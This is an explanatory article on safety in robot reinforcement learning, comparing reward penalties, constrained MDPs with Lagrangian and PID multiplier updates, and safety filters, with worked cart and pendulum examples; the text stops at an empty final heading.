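# Safety constraints in robot learning: barrier functions and model-based control compared with reward penalties

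## What it means for a learning robot to be safe

In reinforcement learning, a robot acquires a skill by trial and error. The robot acts, a formula chosen by the engineer scores the outcome, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to raise the score. Robots have learned a wide range of skills this way, but the usual algorithms optimise only the score. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) points out that these algorithms do not guarantee safety, either while the robot is learning or once it is at work. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns points for speed. The car may score well by driving fast, which increases the risk of hitting someone.

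Engineers can make a learning robot safer in two broad ways. They can subtract from the robot's reward when something unsafe happens, which is a reward penalty, or they can add a separate mechanism that limits which actions it may take. Which approach is adequate depends on what "safe" has to mean for the job, and people use the word for several different properties.

### A cart, a wall and some vocabulary

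Suppose a cart is rolling along a straight track towards a wall. Its *state* is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment, in this case its distance d to the wall, in metres, and its speed v towards it. A larger robot's state would also include quantities such as heading and joint angles. The *action*, or control input in control engineering, is the command sent to the motors. The cart's action u is an acceleration, which its motor and brakes limit to between −2 and +2 m/s².

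The *dynamics* are the law by which the state changes. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, write them in a form that fits many robots:

x' = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state and x' its rate of change. The drift, f(x), is how the state changes when the action is zero, and g(x) gives the direction and strength of the action's effect on the state. For the cart, d' = −v and v' = u, so f(x) is the pair (−v, 0) and g(x) is the pair (0, 1). Because the first entry of g(x) is zero, the action changes the speed at once but changes the distance only later, through the speed, and this delay causes much of the difficulty in this subject.

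A *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to an action. "Accelerate until the wall is 1.5 m away, then brake" is a policy. Some policies are partly random, giving each action a probability, which helps a learning robot try new actions.

After every step the robot receives a *reward*, a single number r. The quantity to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

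G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much weight the sum gives to later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the same reward now. The *value function* V(x) is the best return that any policy can obtain from state x. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) stress in *Safe Value Functions* that it summarises the robot's whole future behaviour in one number per state. To work, a penalty for crashing must give the states that lead to a crash a lower value than the alternatives.

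### Failed states and doomed states

The *failure set* is the set of states the robot must never reach. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) describes it with a constraint function c(x) that is negative exactly where the robot has failed. For the cart, c(x) is d, its distance from the wall. The cart fails when d < 0, which would put it inside the wall, so stopping just as it touches the wall (d = 0) is not a failure.

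At 2 m/s, the cart needs v²/(2 × 2) = 1 m to stop under full braking. If it is 0.8 m from the wall, it has not yet crashed, and a program that checks only the distance will detect no problem, but no action can prevent a crash. Even if the cart brakes fully and immediately, it reaches the wall 0.55 seconds later, still moving at 0.89 m/s.

A robot in such a state has not yet failed but can no longer avoid failing. Roboticists have long known this idea as *Inevitable collision states*. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a large wall, and notes that the region grows with the square of the speed. The cart needs 0.25 m to stop at 1 m/s, 1 m at 2 m/s and 4 m at 4 m/s. For a robot with no momentum, the region would shrink to the obstacle itself, and checking distances would be enough.

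Removing both failed and doomed states leaves the *viability kernel*, the largest set of states from which the robot can still avoid failure forever. For a cart moving towards the wall, the kernel consists of the states with d ≥ v²/4. Massiani and colleagues note that a robot that leaves the kernel will fail within a finite time, whatever it does next. Requiring the robot only to stay out of the failure set at each step is therefore too weak, because it may eventually reach a state where no action meets that requirement.

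A robot can be certain to break a safety rule even when it is standing still. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, uses an upright pendulum with a mass of 2 kg on a 1 m arm, a motor that can supply 3 N·m of torque, and a rule that the arm may lean at most 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees). Suppose the arm is at rest at 0.2 radians. It is well within the limit, but gravity exerts a torque of almost 4 N·m, which is more than the motor can counter, so the arm will fall past the limit.

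The kernel therefore depends on the whole situation, not just the obstacle. According to Derajić, a safe way out depends on the robot's dynamics, motor limits and sensor range, and on how the obstacles move. If the floor is wet and the cart can brake at only 1 m/s², its stopping distance from 2 m/s doubles to 2 m. On a dry floor, if its sensor reaches only 0.8 m ahead, it must not exceed 1.78 m/s, even when the track looks empty.

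It is hard to compute whether a robot can stay safe forever, so *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a finite-horizon version of the kernel. This is reasonable if the horizon is long enough, but a short horizon can miss a crash that is already unavoidable. The cart at 0.8 m would pass a half-second check, then hit the wall 0.05 seconds later.

A viable state can also leave little room for error. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) describes a toy spaceship, hovering against gravity, with five possible states. State 5 is the crash, and from state 4 a crash is unavoidable. States 1, 2 and 3 are viable, but in state 3 only one of the three available thrust settings keeps the ship from crashing, and the ship can never get back to states 1 and 2. Heim and colleagues propose measuring a state's room for error by counting the actions that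 preserve viability, because dividing states into safe and unsafe does not show how much room there is.

### Staying inside a safe set

A robot in the viability kernel can avoid failure, but whether it does depends on its policy. A set of states is *forward invariant* under a policy if a robot that starts in the set and follows the policy never leaves it. Ames and colleagues define safety as forward invariance.

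Whether a set is forward invariant depends on the policy. A cart that accelerates all the way to the wall starts in the kernel and then leaves it, so the kernel is not forward invariant under that policy. It is forward invariant under a policy that applies full brakes as soon as d falls to v²/4. Smaller sets can also be forward invariant. A cart that never brakes harder than 1 m/s² can stay within the states where d ≥ v²/2, but at 2 m/s it must start braking 2 m from the wall, when 1 m would have been enough. Wabersich and colleagues warn that a needlessly small set restricts the robot without making it safer. However, the smaller set leaves braking power in reserve and is often easier to find, while the exact kernel is impractical to compute for many real machines. Given a forward invariant set, a control barrier function expresses the requirement to stay inside it as an inequality that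 the robot can check for each action.

### Three demands that are easy to confuse

Forward invariance defines safety for one policy on one robot, but a learning robot runs a series of policies, each many times. This creates three separate requirements: the robot must be safe during training, the finished policy must be safe, and every run must be safe, even if the average over runs is good.

Safety during training concerns every policy the learning algorithm produces, including the clumsy early ones. On real hardware, a crash can damage the robot, someone has to set it up again, and, as Heim and colleagues observe, a failure often gives the algorithm little information about how to improve. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) contrasts learning to handle a fragile object, where guarantees must hold from the first attempt, with tasks that allow safe practice.

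Safe training requires prior knowledge. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) state in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about the unknown dynamics, so the problem has no solution. For example, a cart with untested brakes has to use them to reveal how well they work, and somebody must already know enough to start the experiment far from the wall. Zhao and colleagues' survey found that methods that are safe during training either need substantial knowledge of the environment or start from a safe policy and slowly widen their range. Both kinds explore less freely than methods that aim only for a safe end result.

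Customers and regulators usually ask whether the finished policy is safe. This is a separate question from whether training was safe. A cart that trains with an attendant at an emergency stop may have no collisions in training, then crash on its first day without the attendant. Another cart may hit the wall a thousand times in training and still learn a policy that never hits it again.

The difference between safety on every run and safety on average is harder to see, because the standard formulation limits only the average cost. Most research on safe reinforcement learning uses a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a learning problem in which the goal is to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cumulative cost under a stated limit. "Expected" means averaged over all possible runs. Suppose that people walk along a strip of floor in front of the wall, and that the cart incurs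 a cost of one point for every tenth of a second it spends there. Policy A enters the strip in 100 runs out of 1,000, for a tenth of a second each time. Policy B enters it in one run out of 1,000 and stays for ten seconds. Both have an expected cost of 0.1, so any CMDP limit on that cost allows both or rules out both, although A is a hundred times as likely to enter the strip on any given run.

An engineer who cares about the chance of any intrusion should limit that chance directly. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven ways of stating a limit, from expected cumulative cost to a requirement that holds at every step with probability one. It also shows that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. An expected-cost limit of 0.01 therefore ensures that at most 1%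 of runs include an unsafe step, but it would also reject policy B, which has unsafe steps in only 0.1% of runs. A limit of one point or more does not guarantee anything about the probability.

A safety probability may refer to one step or to a whole run. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts safety into three levels: encouraged, satisfied with a stated probability, and guaranteed. The middle level sets the probability for each time step. If failures were independent, a robot that was 99.9% safe at each step would have about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps (under two minutes at ten steps a second) without a failure. The condition that Mestres and colleagues impose covers the whole run, which is closer to what most people would understand by "99.9% safe".

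For some tasks, a low average number of violations is not safe enough. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a robot hand holding a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. *SB-TRPO* (2025) also criticizes the common practice of allowing a positive cost budget in tasks where any violation is unacceptable.

The demands can also be misread when they are combined. Vignola and colleagues prove that their algorithm is safe, with high probability, in every training episode. They tried a version of it on a remote-controlled race car that learned to drive around a stack of tyres. The car stayed within its cost limit throughout, while a variant that took less account of uncertainty ran up higher costs. But the limit is on expected cost, and they state explicitly that an individual run may exceed it. "Safe throughout training" describes the result accurately, but a reader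 could easily take it to mean that no run ever went over the limit.

### What simulation changes

Most robot learning now begins in a simulator, where a crash uses only a fraction of a second of computing time, so safety during training has little urgency. A simulated cart can hit the wall a million times without harm, and it probably should hit it occasionally so that the algorithm learns to avoid walls. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) finds soft, penalty-like methods suitable for exploration in simulation and reserves strict ones for cases where a single violation would be catastrophic.

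When a policy is trained in a simulator, safety matters once the finished policy runs on a real robot, which it has never controlled before. Mestres and colleagues trained whole-body motions for a Unitree G1 humanoid and collision-free flight for a small Crazyflie drone, then ran the policies on the real robots with no further training. Their theory bounds how far the policy can violate its safety constraint at any stage of learning. Nobody is at risk during simulated training, but the bound means that an engineer can stop early and still have a policy that nearly meets the constraint. They acknowledge that the practical version of their method breaks some of the theory's assumptions.

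A policy that is safe in simulation can still be unsafe on the real robot if the simulator is inaccurate. Suppose the simulated brakes decelerate the robot at 2 m/s², but the real ones manage only 1.6 m/s². A policy that learned to start braking from 2 m/s exactly 1 m from the wall never crashes in simulation, but it will hit the real wall at 0.89 m/s. If the robot keeps learning after delivery, to adapt to a new floor or a heavier load, safety during training matters as much as it would if the robot had never trained in simulation.

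### Where a safety mechanism can act

An engineer can make a learning robot safer in three places. The first is the reward, where the engineer subtracts a penalty for failure and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. The second is the training problem, where the algorithm receives a separate safety constraint and searches for the best policy that satisfies it. The third is between the policy and the motors, where a *safety filter* checks each action the policy proposes, called the *nominal action*, and changes it as little as possible if it is unsafe. Only the filter acts on each command as it is issued. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) argues that training-time methods shape how the robot tends to behave without ensuring that it respects its limits in every state it meets. But a filter needs a model of the robot, and Mestres and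 colleagues note that adding a filter does not by itself find the best policy under the constraint. The 2025 review recommends using both, with soft shaping in training and a strict filter in operation. The penalty is much the simplest of the three to add, and it has more theoretical support than its reputation as a rule of thumb suggests. Massiani and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, some finite penalty is large enough to make the optimal policy safe.

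## Deciding whether a reward penalty is enough

Engineers often choose a crash penalty by trial and error: they pick a number, train the robot, and pick a bigger number if it still hits things. Massiani and colleagues worked out when this can succeed and what the number depends on. They compare two problems. In the constrained problem, the learner may choose only among policies that keep the robot in the viability kernel, and it looks for the one with the highest return G. In the penalised problem it may choose any policy π, and it maximises

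G(x, π) − p · ρ(x, π)

from every starting state x. Here p is the penalty and ρ is the *discounted risk*. If the robot fails after t steps, ρ equals γᵗ, and if it never fails, ρ is zero. A failure also ends the run, so the robot earns nothing afterwards. What matters is whether the best policies for the penalised problem are also the best ones for the constrained problem.

### Why a large enough penalty works

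The proof's main assumption is that every doomed robot fails within some fixed number of steps T, whatever it does. The cart satisfies this assumption. If its top speed is 4 m/s, a doomed cart delays the crash longest by braking fully, but it still hits the wall within 2 seconds, or about 20 steps at ten decisions a second.

In theory, other machines break the assumption. The motor of the pendulum described earlier can just hold the arm still at a lean of about 0.154 radians. If the arm starts a thousandth of a radian beyond that point, it takes about 1.8 seconds to fall past its limit of 0.3 radians. If it starts a millionth of a radian beyond, it takes about 4 seconds, and the time grows without limit as the start gets closer to that point. Massiani and colleagues argue that this is usually a flaw of smooth equations near the edge of the kernel. A common model of walking predicts unavoidable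 falls that take infinitely many steps, whereas in practice a walker that can avoid falling can stop within two steps. The assumption also always holds if the model has finitely many states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), which also uses penalties to train robots, makes much the same assumption so that a planner that looks far enough ahead can recognise every doomed state.

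Suppose the robot is in the kernel and considers an action that would take it out. If it leaves, at best it collects the highest possible reward at every step and delays the crash for the full T steps. If it stays, at worst it lands in the least valuable safe state. When p is large enough, even the best outcome of leaving is worse than the worst outcome of staying. The robot can then improve on any policy that fails from a viable state by following it up to the last moment inside the kernel and switching to a safe policy, so no such policy can be optimal.

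A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so its return is the same in the penalised problem as in the original one. If the penalty p is above the threshold, the best policy in the penalised problem is safe, and it is therefore also the best policy in the constrained problem. Larger penalties work too, because raising p from 100 to 100,000 lowers the value of doomed states without changing the value of any safe state.

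### How large the penalty has to be

For a robot that acts in discrete steps, Massiani and colleagues show that any penalty above this threshold is enough:

p* = [ R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (a − b)/γ − m ] / γᵀ

R is the highest reward per step that a doomed robot can collect, and multiplying it by the fraction that follows gives the discounted total over T + 1 steps. a is the highest reward for any action that does not keep the robot in the kernel, and b is the lowest reward for any action that does. The worst safe value, m, is the lowest return that the best safe policy obtains from any state in the kernel. Dividing by γᵀ accounts for the delay of up to T steps before the robot receives the penalty.

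Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst safe value is 0, and a doomed robot fails within 50 steps. Then R = a = 1, b = m = 0 and T = 50. With γ = 0.99, the bracketed sum is 40.1 + 1.01, and dividing it by 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605 gives a threshold of about 68. With γ = 0.9, the sum falls to 9.95 + 1.11, but dividing it by 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.00515 raises the threshold to about 2,150.

A short-sighted robot needs the larger penalty because it barely registers a distant crash. If the crash is 50 steps away, a penalty of 100 counts for about 60 points at γ = 0.99 and for about half a point at γ = 0.9. Meanwhile, the rewards it collects in the first few steps on the way to the crash still count almost in full. The formula gives these thresholds for the same range of rewards:

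| Discount factor | Failure within 10 steps | Within 20 steps | Within 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 23 | 82 | 2,150 |
| 0.99 | 13 | 24 | 68 |
| 0.999 | 12 | 22 | 53 |

An engineer can also reduce the penalty needed by applying it earlier. Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the earlier of two linked unsafe states. With γ = 0.9, the cart needs a penalty of about 82 if it is applied when the cart reaches the wall. If the engineer instead ends the run and applies the penalty as soon as the cart is too close to stop, T falls to 0 and the threshold to about 2. However, this requires knowing where the kernel ends, and an engineer who knows that could also build a safety filter.

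Making the robot more far-sighted does not always solve the problem. Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 0, for instance because the robot loses a point every second, and that from some safe state it can never stop losing points. The worst safe value is then −10 at γ = 0.9, −100 at γ = 0.99 and −1,000 at γ = 0.999. If failure again comes within 50 steps, the penalty thresholds are about 2,160, 167 and 1,050. The threshold rises again at γ = 0.999 because crashing becomes attractive as a way to end the losses.

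How large a penalty must be depends on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues show this with a simulated satellite that has one thruster and must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When they gave it one point for reaching its target orbit and nothing elsewhere, any penalty above zero was enough, because a satellite that could no longer avoid failure couldn't earn anything. They then rewarded it for being near the target height at any speed, a common way to make learning easier. Satellites speeding past the target now earned points too, and the required penalty rose to 111. Subtracting points for high speed and thruster use raised it to 136. Rewarding a cart for speed also gives points to a system that is bound to fail, because the cart earns most when it can no longer stop.

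The formula gives a penalty that is sufficient but often larger than the robot needs, and its inputs are hard to know for a real machine. It is mainly useful for showing an engineer which way to adjust the design.

### From the optimal policy to a trained one

The theorem applies only to the optimal policy, and a learning algorithm tries many other policies before reaching it. The algorithm usually first encounters the penalty when the robot crashes, so an engineer who needs the robot to be safe during training has to add another safeguard.

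The algorithm may also never reach the exact optimum. Massiani and colleagues say their analysis no longer holds when a neural network represents the values, because adjusting the value of one state also changes the values of others, and a safe state can end up with part of a doomed state's penalty. They leave open whether a finite penalty still ensures safety in that case. In the satellite example, with a penalty of 1, the best option outside the kernel was worth only 0.0054 less than the worst option inside, so a network with errors of 0.01 could rank them in the wrong order. A larger penalty widens the gap, but Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large one can make the robot explore poorly and the numerical problem hard to solve.

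More training does not necessarily remove these errors. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that a safer policy produces fewer violations to learn from. This makes the algorithm's estimate of which states are safe less accurate, and eventually makes the policy worse. They describe this for methods that estimate safety separately from reward, but a penalised value function also has fewer violations to learn from as the policy becomes safer.

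A very large penalty can also teach the robot to do nothing. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) tests published reward functions for self-driving cars by calculating how many kilometres a car must drive per collision for driving to score as well as standing still. If a car earns one point per kilometre and loses 100 points per collision, it breaks even at one collision per 100 km, which would be a terrible record for a human driver. With a penalty of a million points, it would break even at one collision per million kilometres. But early in training the car collides far more often than that, so staying parked scores higher than driving, and the algorithm may get stuck on that policy. The useful penalty therefore depends on how well the car currently drives, and it generally has to grow as the driving improves.

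Some popular algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, add a bonus for keeping the policy random, which helps the robot explore. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) proved in *Viability of Future Actions* that with this bonus no finite penalty reproduces the constrained solution exactly, although a larger penalty can bring the robot as close to it as desired. The optimal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the action's value and the *temperature* α is the weight of the bonus, so no action's probability is ever zero. If α is 1 and the robot has one safe action and one unsafe action worth 10 points less, it picks the unsafe one about once in 22,000 tries. Over 1,000 such choices, it has a 4.4% chance of doing so at least once. The robot can avoid this by always taking the most likely action after training, which is safe once the penalty exceeds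 a finite threshold.

The bonus also tends to steer the robot away from states with few safe actions. In a state with n viable actions, a safe policy can earn a bonus of at most α ln n, which is zero if only one action is safe, as in state 3 of the toy spaceship. In a small grid world with a cliff, the most likely path moved away from the cliff as the temperature rose, though this made the route longer. Experiments on standard benchmarks also suggest that policies trained with the bonus cope better with noisy actions, but there is no general proof yet.

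### Letting the algorithm find the penalty

The 2021 theorem assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. On a slippery floor, a robot may be unable to rule out a crash, so the most an engineer can ask for is the lowest possible probability of one. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) study penalties for this case in *ROSARL*. Their *Minmax penalty* is the smallest one that gives the optimal policy the lowest possible probability of a crash, regardless of the task rewards.

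Two properties of the environment bound the penalty needed to make the robot prefer safer policies. The *diameter* D measures how long a run can last on average before the robot reaches some end state, and the *controllability* C measures how much the robot's choices can change its chance of failure. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that each failure incurs a penalty p, and that any two policies with different failure probabilities differ in those probabilities by at least C. Switching to the safer policy saves at least pC in expected penalties and gives up at most D points of reward, so a penalty above D/C is enough. If runs last 50 steps and the robot has full control over whether it crashes, any penalty above 50 points is enough. If it can reduce the chance of a crash by only 10 percentage points, the threshold rises to 500.

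Calculating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the algorithm estimate a sufficient penalty while it learns the task. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) simplifies this to a single rule, which uses the difference between the highest and lowest state values the algorithm has estimated so far as the penalty. The rule works with any standard learning algorithm and adds no settings for the engineer to tune.

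Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that, in a simple chain of states, too small a penalty led to unsafe behaviour and too large a penalty slowed learning. In a grid world with lava, the robot learned a short route past the lava when it rarely slipped and a longer, safer one when it slipped often. The researchers also tested the learned penalty in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, where the robot had to reach a goal without touching a hazard. Algorithms built to respect a cost limit still failed fairly often, even with that limit set to zero. The learned penalty reduced failures sharply, though the robot collected less reward because it took fewer risks.

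This is good evidence for penalties when the acceptable number of failures is zero and crashes in training do not matter. But the rule is a heuristic. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no state is worth more than 10 points, so the penalty starts at 10 or less. The formula's guarantee for a slow failure requires a penalty of 2,150. The penalty can grow past 10 only after crashes push some estimated values below zero.

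### When some risk is allowed

Many requirements allow a little risk, such as keeping the average cost below a set limit. For these requirements, a fixed penalty can fail even if the algorithm finds the exact optimum. Massiani and colleagues show this with a system that has one safe state and one failure state. The robot can stay where it is and earn nothing, or move to the failure state and earn one point. The discount factor is 0.1, and the discounted risk may be at most 0.01.

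Suppose the robot makes this choice once and moves with probability θ. The failure comes one step later, so the discounted risk is 0.1θ, and the limit allows θ to be at most 0.1. More movement means more reward, so the right answer is exactly θ = 0.1. With a penalty p in place of the limit, the robot's expected score is

θ(1 − 0.1p)

If p is below 10, the score rises with θ and the robot always fails. If p is above 10, the robot never moves and gives up reward that the limit would have allowed. If p is exactly 10, the score is zero for every θ, so all policies are optimal, including the right one and one that is certain to fail. The score does not include the limit of 0.01, so a robot with a limit of 0.05 would face the same three outcomes. If the allowed risk were zero, however, any penalty above 10 would give the right answer, and the threshold formula also gives 10 for this system.

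In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue more broadly against fixed penalties in deep learning. The common practice is to multiply the quantity to be limited by a fixed weight c and add it to the training objective. Their simplest example is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. With ε = 0.5, the best choice is x = π/6, where cos x is 0.866, because cos x falls as x grows and π/6 is the largest x that the limit allows.

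The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin x is 0 but cos x is 1, the worst possible score on the task. At c = 1, both ends are minima. No value of c puts the minimum at π/6, because the curve bulges upwards between the ends, so its lowest point is always at one of them. When c is about 0.577, the Lagrange multiplier for this limit, the slopes of the two terms cancel at π/6, but the curve has its maximum there.

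This is consistent with the theorem that a large enough penalty works, because the theorem is about penalties that apply only to the excess over the limit. With such a penalty, the objective becomes cos x + c · max(0, sin x − 0.5), and for any c above 1.73 its minimum is at exactly π/6. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism. If the limit is zero, as with a rule that the robot must never crash, penalizing the whole cost is the same as penalizing the excess.

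A robot with a nonzero budget for its average cost cannot easily use the second kind. It receives its reward during a run, and a single run does not show whether the average over all runs is above or below the budget. The penalty therefore has to apply to every unit of cost, including the units the budget allows.

Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights across six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest gave 54% or less, and the six largest gave 75% or more. When they instead adjusted the weight automatically during training, 15 of the 20 adjustment speeds they tried reached the target. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. They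 concede that a finer search might have found a good weight. The experiments did not involve robots, but robot learning has the same problem because testing each new weight requires another full training run.

Their last objection is about accountability. If a team raises the permitted chance of a collision from one run in a thousand to one in a hundred, anyone who reads the specification can see the change and object. If the team instead lowers the collision penalty from 100 to 60, the risk may rise just as much, but the change looks like routine tuning. Testers can also check the robot against a stated limit. The objection applies even to a rule that forbids all crashes, if that rule appears only as a number in the reward.

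Ramirez and colleagues limit their argument to non-negotiable requirements. They accept that penalties suit preferences and that a fixed penalty is often an adequate baseline. Training against a constraint can oscillate or fail to settle, and a robot that meets its limit in training may still exceed it in use. For the cart, an engineer could reasonably penalize jerky motion, wasted energy, or each correction by a safety filter, since nobody needs those quantities to stay below an exact figure. A penalty can also be enough to teach the cart in simulation never to hit the wall, if somebody then tests the finished policy. If the contract allows the cart to spend at most one second per shift in the strip where people walk, the engineer should give the learning algorithm that limit directly.

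## Training against a stated limit

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the constrained Markov decision process as

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the budget. If the cart again incurs one point of cost for every tenth of a second it spends in the strip where people walk, and the contract allows one second there per shift, d is 10. A robot can also have several kinds of cost, each with its own budget.

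If the robot has a modest number of states and known dynamics, a computer can solve this problem exactly. Let x(s, a) be the discounted share of time that the robot spends taking action a in state s. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so the problem becomes a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. The best policy may have to be random, as in the earlier example with one safe state and one failure state, where the best policy was to move with probability 0.1. A walking robot has far too many states for this method, so engineers rely on approximations.

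### A penalty that adjusts itself

The usual approximation is the Lagrangian method, which combines reward and cost into one quantity:

L = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

For a fixed *multiplier* λ, maximising L is the same as training with an ordinary penalty of λ per point of cost. The difference is that the algorithm measures the policy's cost after each round of training and adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_C − d))

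The penalty λ rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below it. The constant K sets how fast λ changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the limit.

Suppose the strip is a shortcut, and x points of cost per shift earn the cart 3x − 0.05x² points of reward. With no limit, it would settle at x = 30, or three seconds in the strip. Each round of training moves the policy part of the way towards its current optimum:

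x ← x + 5(3 − 0.1x − λ)

The bracket is the extra reward gained from one more point of cost, minus the multiplier. At the limit of x = 10, that extra reward is 2 points, so the correct multiplier is 2.

Let the multiplier λ start at 0 and K be 0.1. In the first round the cost is 30, which is 20 over the limit, so λ rises to 2. This is already the correct value, but the policy has only begun to respond. The next measured cost is 20, so λ rises to 3. In the third round the cost is exactly 10, so λ stays at 3. This value is too high, and the cart cuts its time in the strip to half the allowed amount. λ then falls, the cost climbs again, and by the eighth round the cost is back over the limit at 11.25.

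The multiplier overshoots because it is a running sum of past violations, so it starts to fall only after the cost has dropped below the limit. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) note that control engineers call this rule *integral control*, and that it tends to oscillate when badly tuned. The cart's swings die out because its response to λ never changes, but in a real training run the response changes as the policy learns new ways to earn reward, and the cost measurements are noisy. In one of Stooke and colleagues' tasks, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training.

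Raising K reduces the swings, but when Stooke and colleagues made the multiplier change very fast, it jumped between extremes and the robot ended up with less reward. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) describe the limiting case in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Because L is linear in λ, an algorithm that picked the exact best multiplier for a fixed policy would always choose either zero or the largest value allowed. Their alternative avoids this jumping and met the average-cost budget in all six settings they tested.

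### Damping the oscillation

Stooke and colleagues replaced the running sum with a PID controller, whose initials stand for its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

λ = max(0, K_P · (current excess) + K_I · (sum of past excesses) + K_D · (latest rise in cost))

The integral term is the earlier rule for updating the penalty. The proportional term responds to the current violation and falls to zero when the cost returns to the limit. The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still under the limit, and has no effect when the cost is falling.

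The table repeats the cart example with K_I = 0.1 and then adds a small proportional term, K_P = 0.05. The algorithm sets each multiplier after measuring the cost listed beside it.

| Round | Cost, integral only | λ | Cost, with proportional term | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2.0 | 30 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.0 | 15 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.0 | 8.8 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
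| 6 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 10 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 11.3 | 1.9 | 10.1 | 2.0 |

The reason is the same as for a weight on a spring. Take a policy with a single parameter θ, and let g(θ) be its excess cost and g′ the slope of g. If θ and λ both change smoothly, combining their two update rules gives

θ″ + Aθ′ + K_I · g · g′ = 0

This is the equation of an oscillator with damping A, which depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost. The proportional term adds K_P(g′)² to the damping. A square is never negative, so the extra term can only help the swings die out.

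Damping can also determine whether the method finds the right solution at all. In the cosine example from the previous section, no fixed weight gave that solution. Ramirez and colleagues found it at every limit they tried by adjusting the multiplier with proportional and integral terms, as long as there was enough damping.

### Constrained policy optimisation

A Lagrangian method corrects a violation after measuring it. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to predict the violation before changing the policy. At each round it looks for the policy with the most reward among those that are close to the current one and that satisfy, in the notation of Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*,

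J_C(current) + (average cost advantage) / (1 − γ) ≤ d

The *cost advantage* of an action is how much more future cost it brings than the current policy would incur on average from the same state. If the current policy has a discounted cost of 24, the limit is 25 and γ is 0.99, the new policy's actions may have an average cost advantage of at most 0.01.

The exact form of CPO guarantees that every policy it produces nearly meets the limit, but it takes too much computation. The practical algorithm therefore replaces the reward and the cost with linear approximations around the current policy. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) notes that this version may break the limit during training. It is also harder to implement, because each round requires solving a small optimisation problem and then searching for a safe step size.

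Other methods keep the penalty weight fixed but apply it only to the excess over the limit, an amount they estimate from a batch of runs. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) adds such a penalty to the training objective, along with a small bonus for staying below the limit. The paper proves that the method can recover the constrained solution if the penalty weight is at least as large as the correct multiplier, though an engineer rarely knows that value in advance.

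### What the benchmarks show

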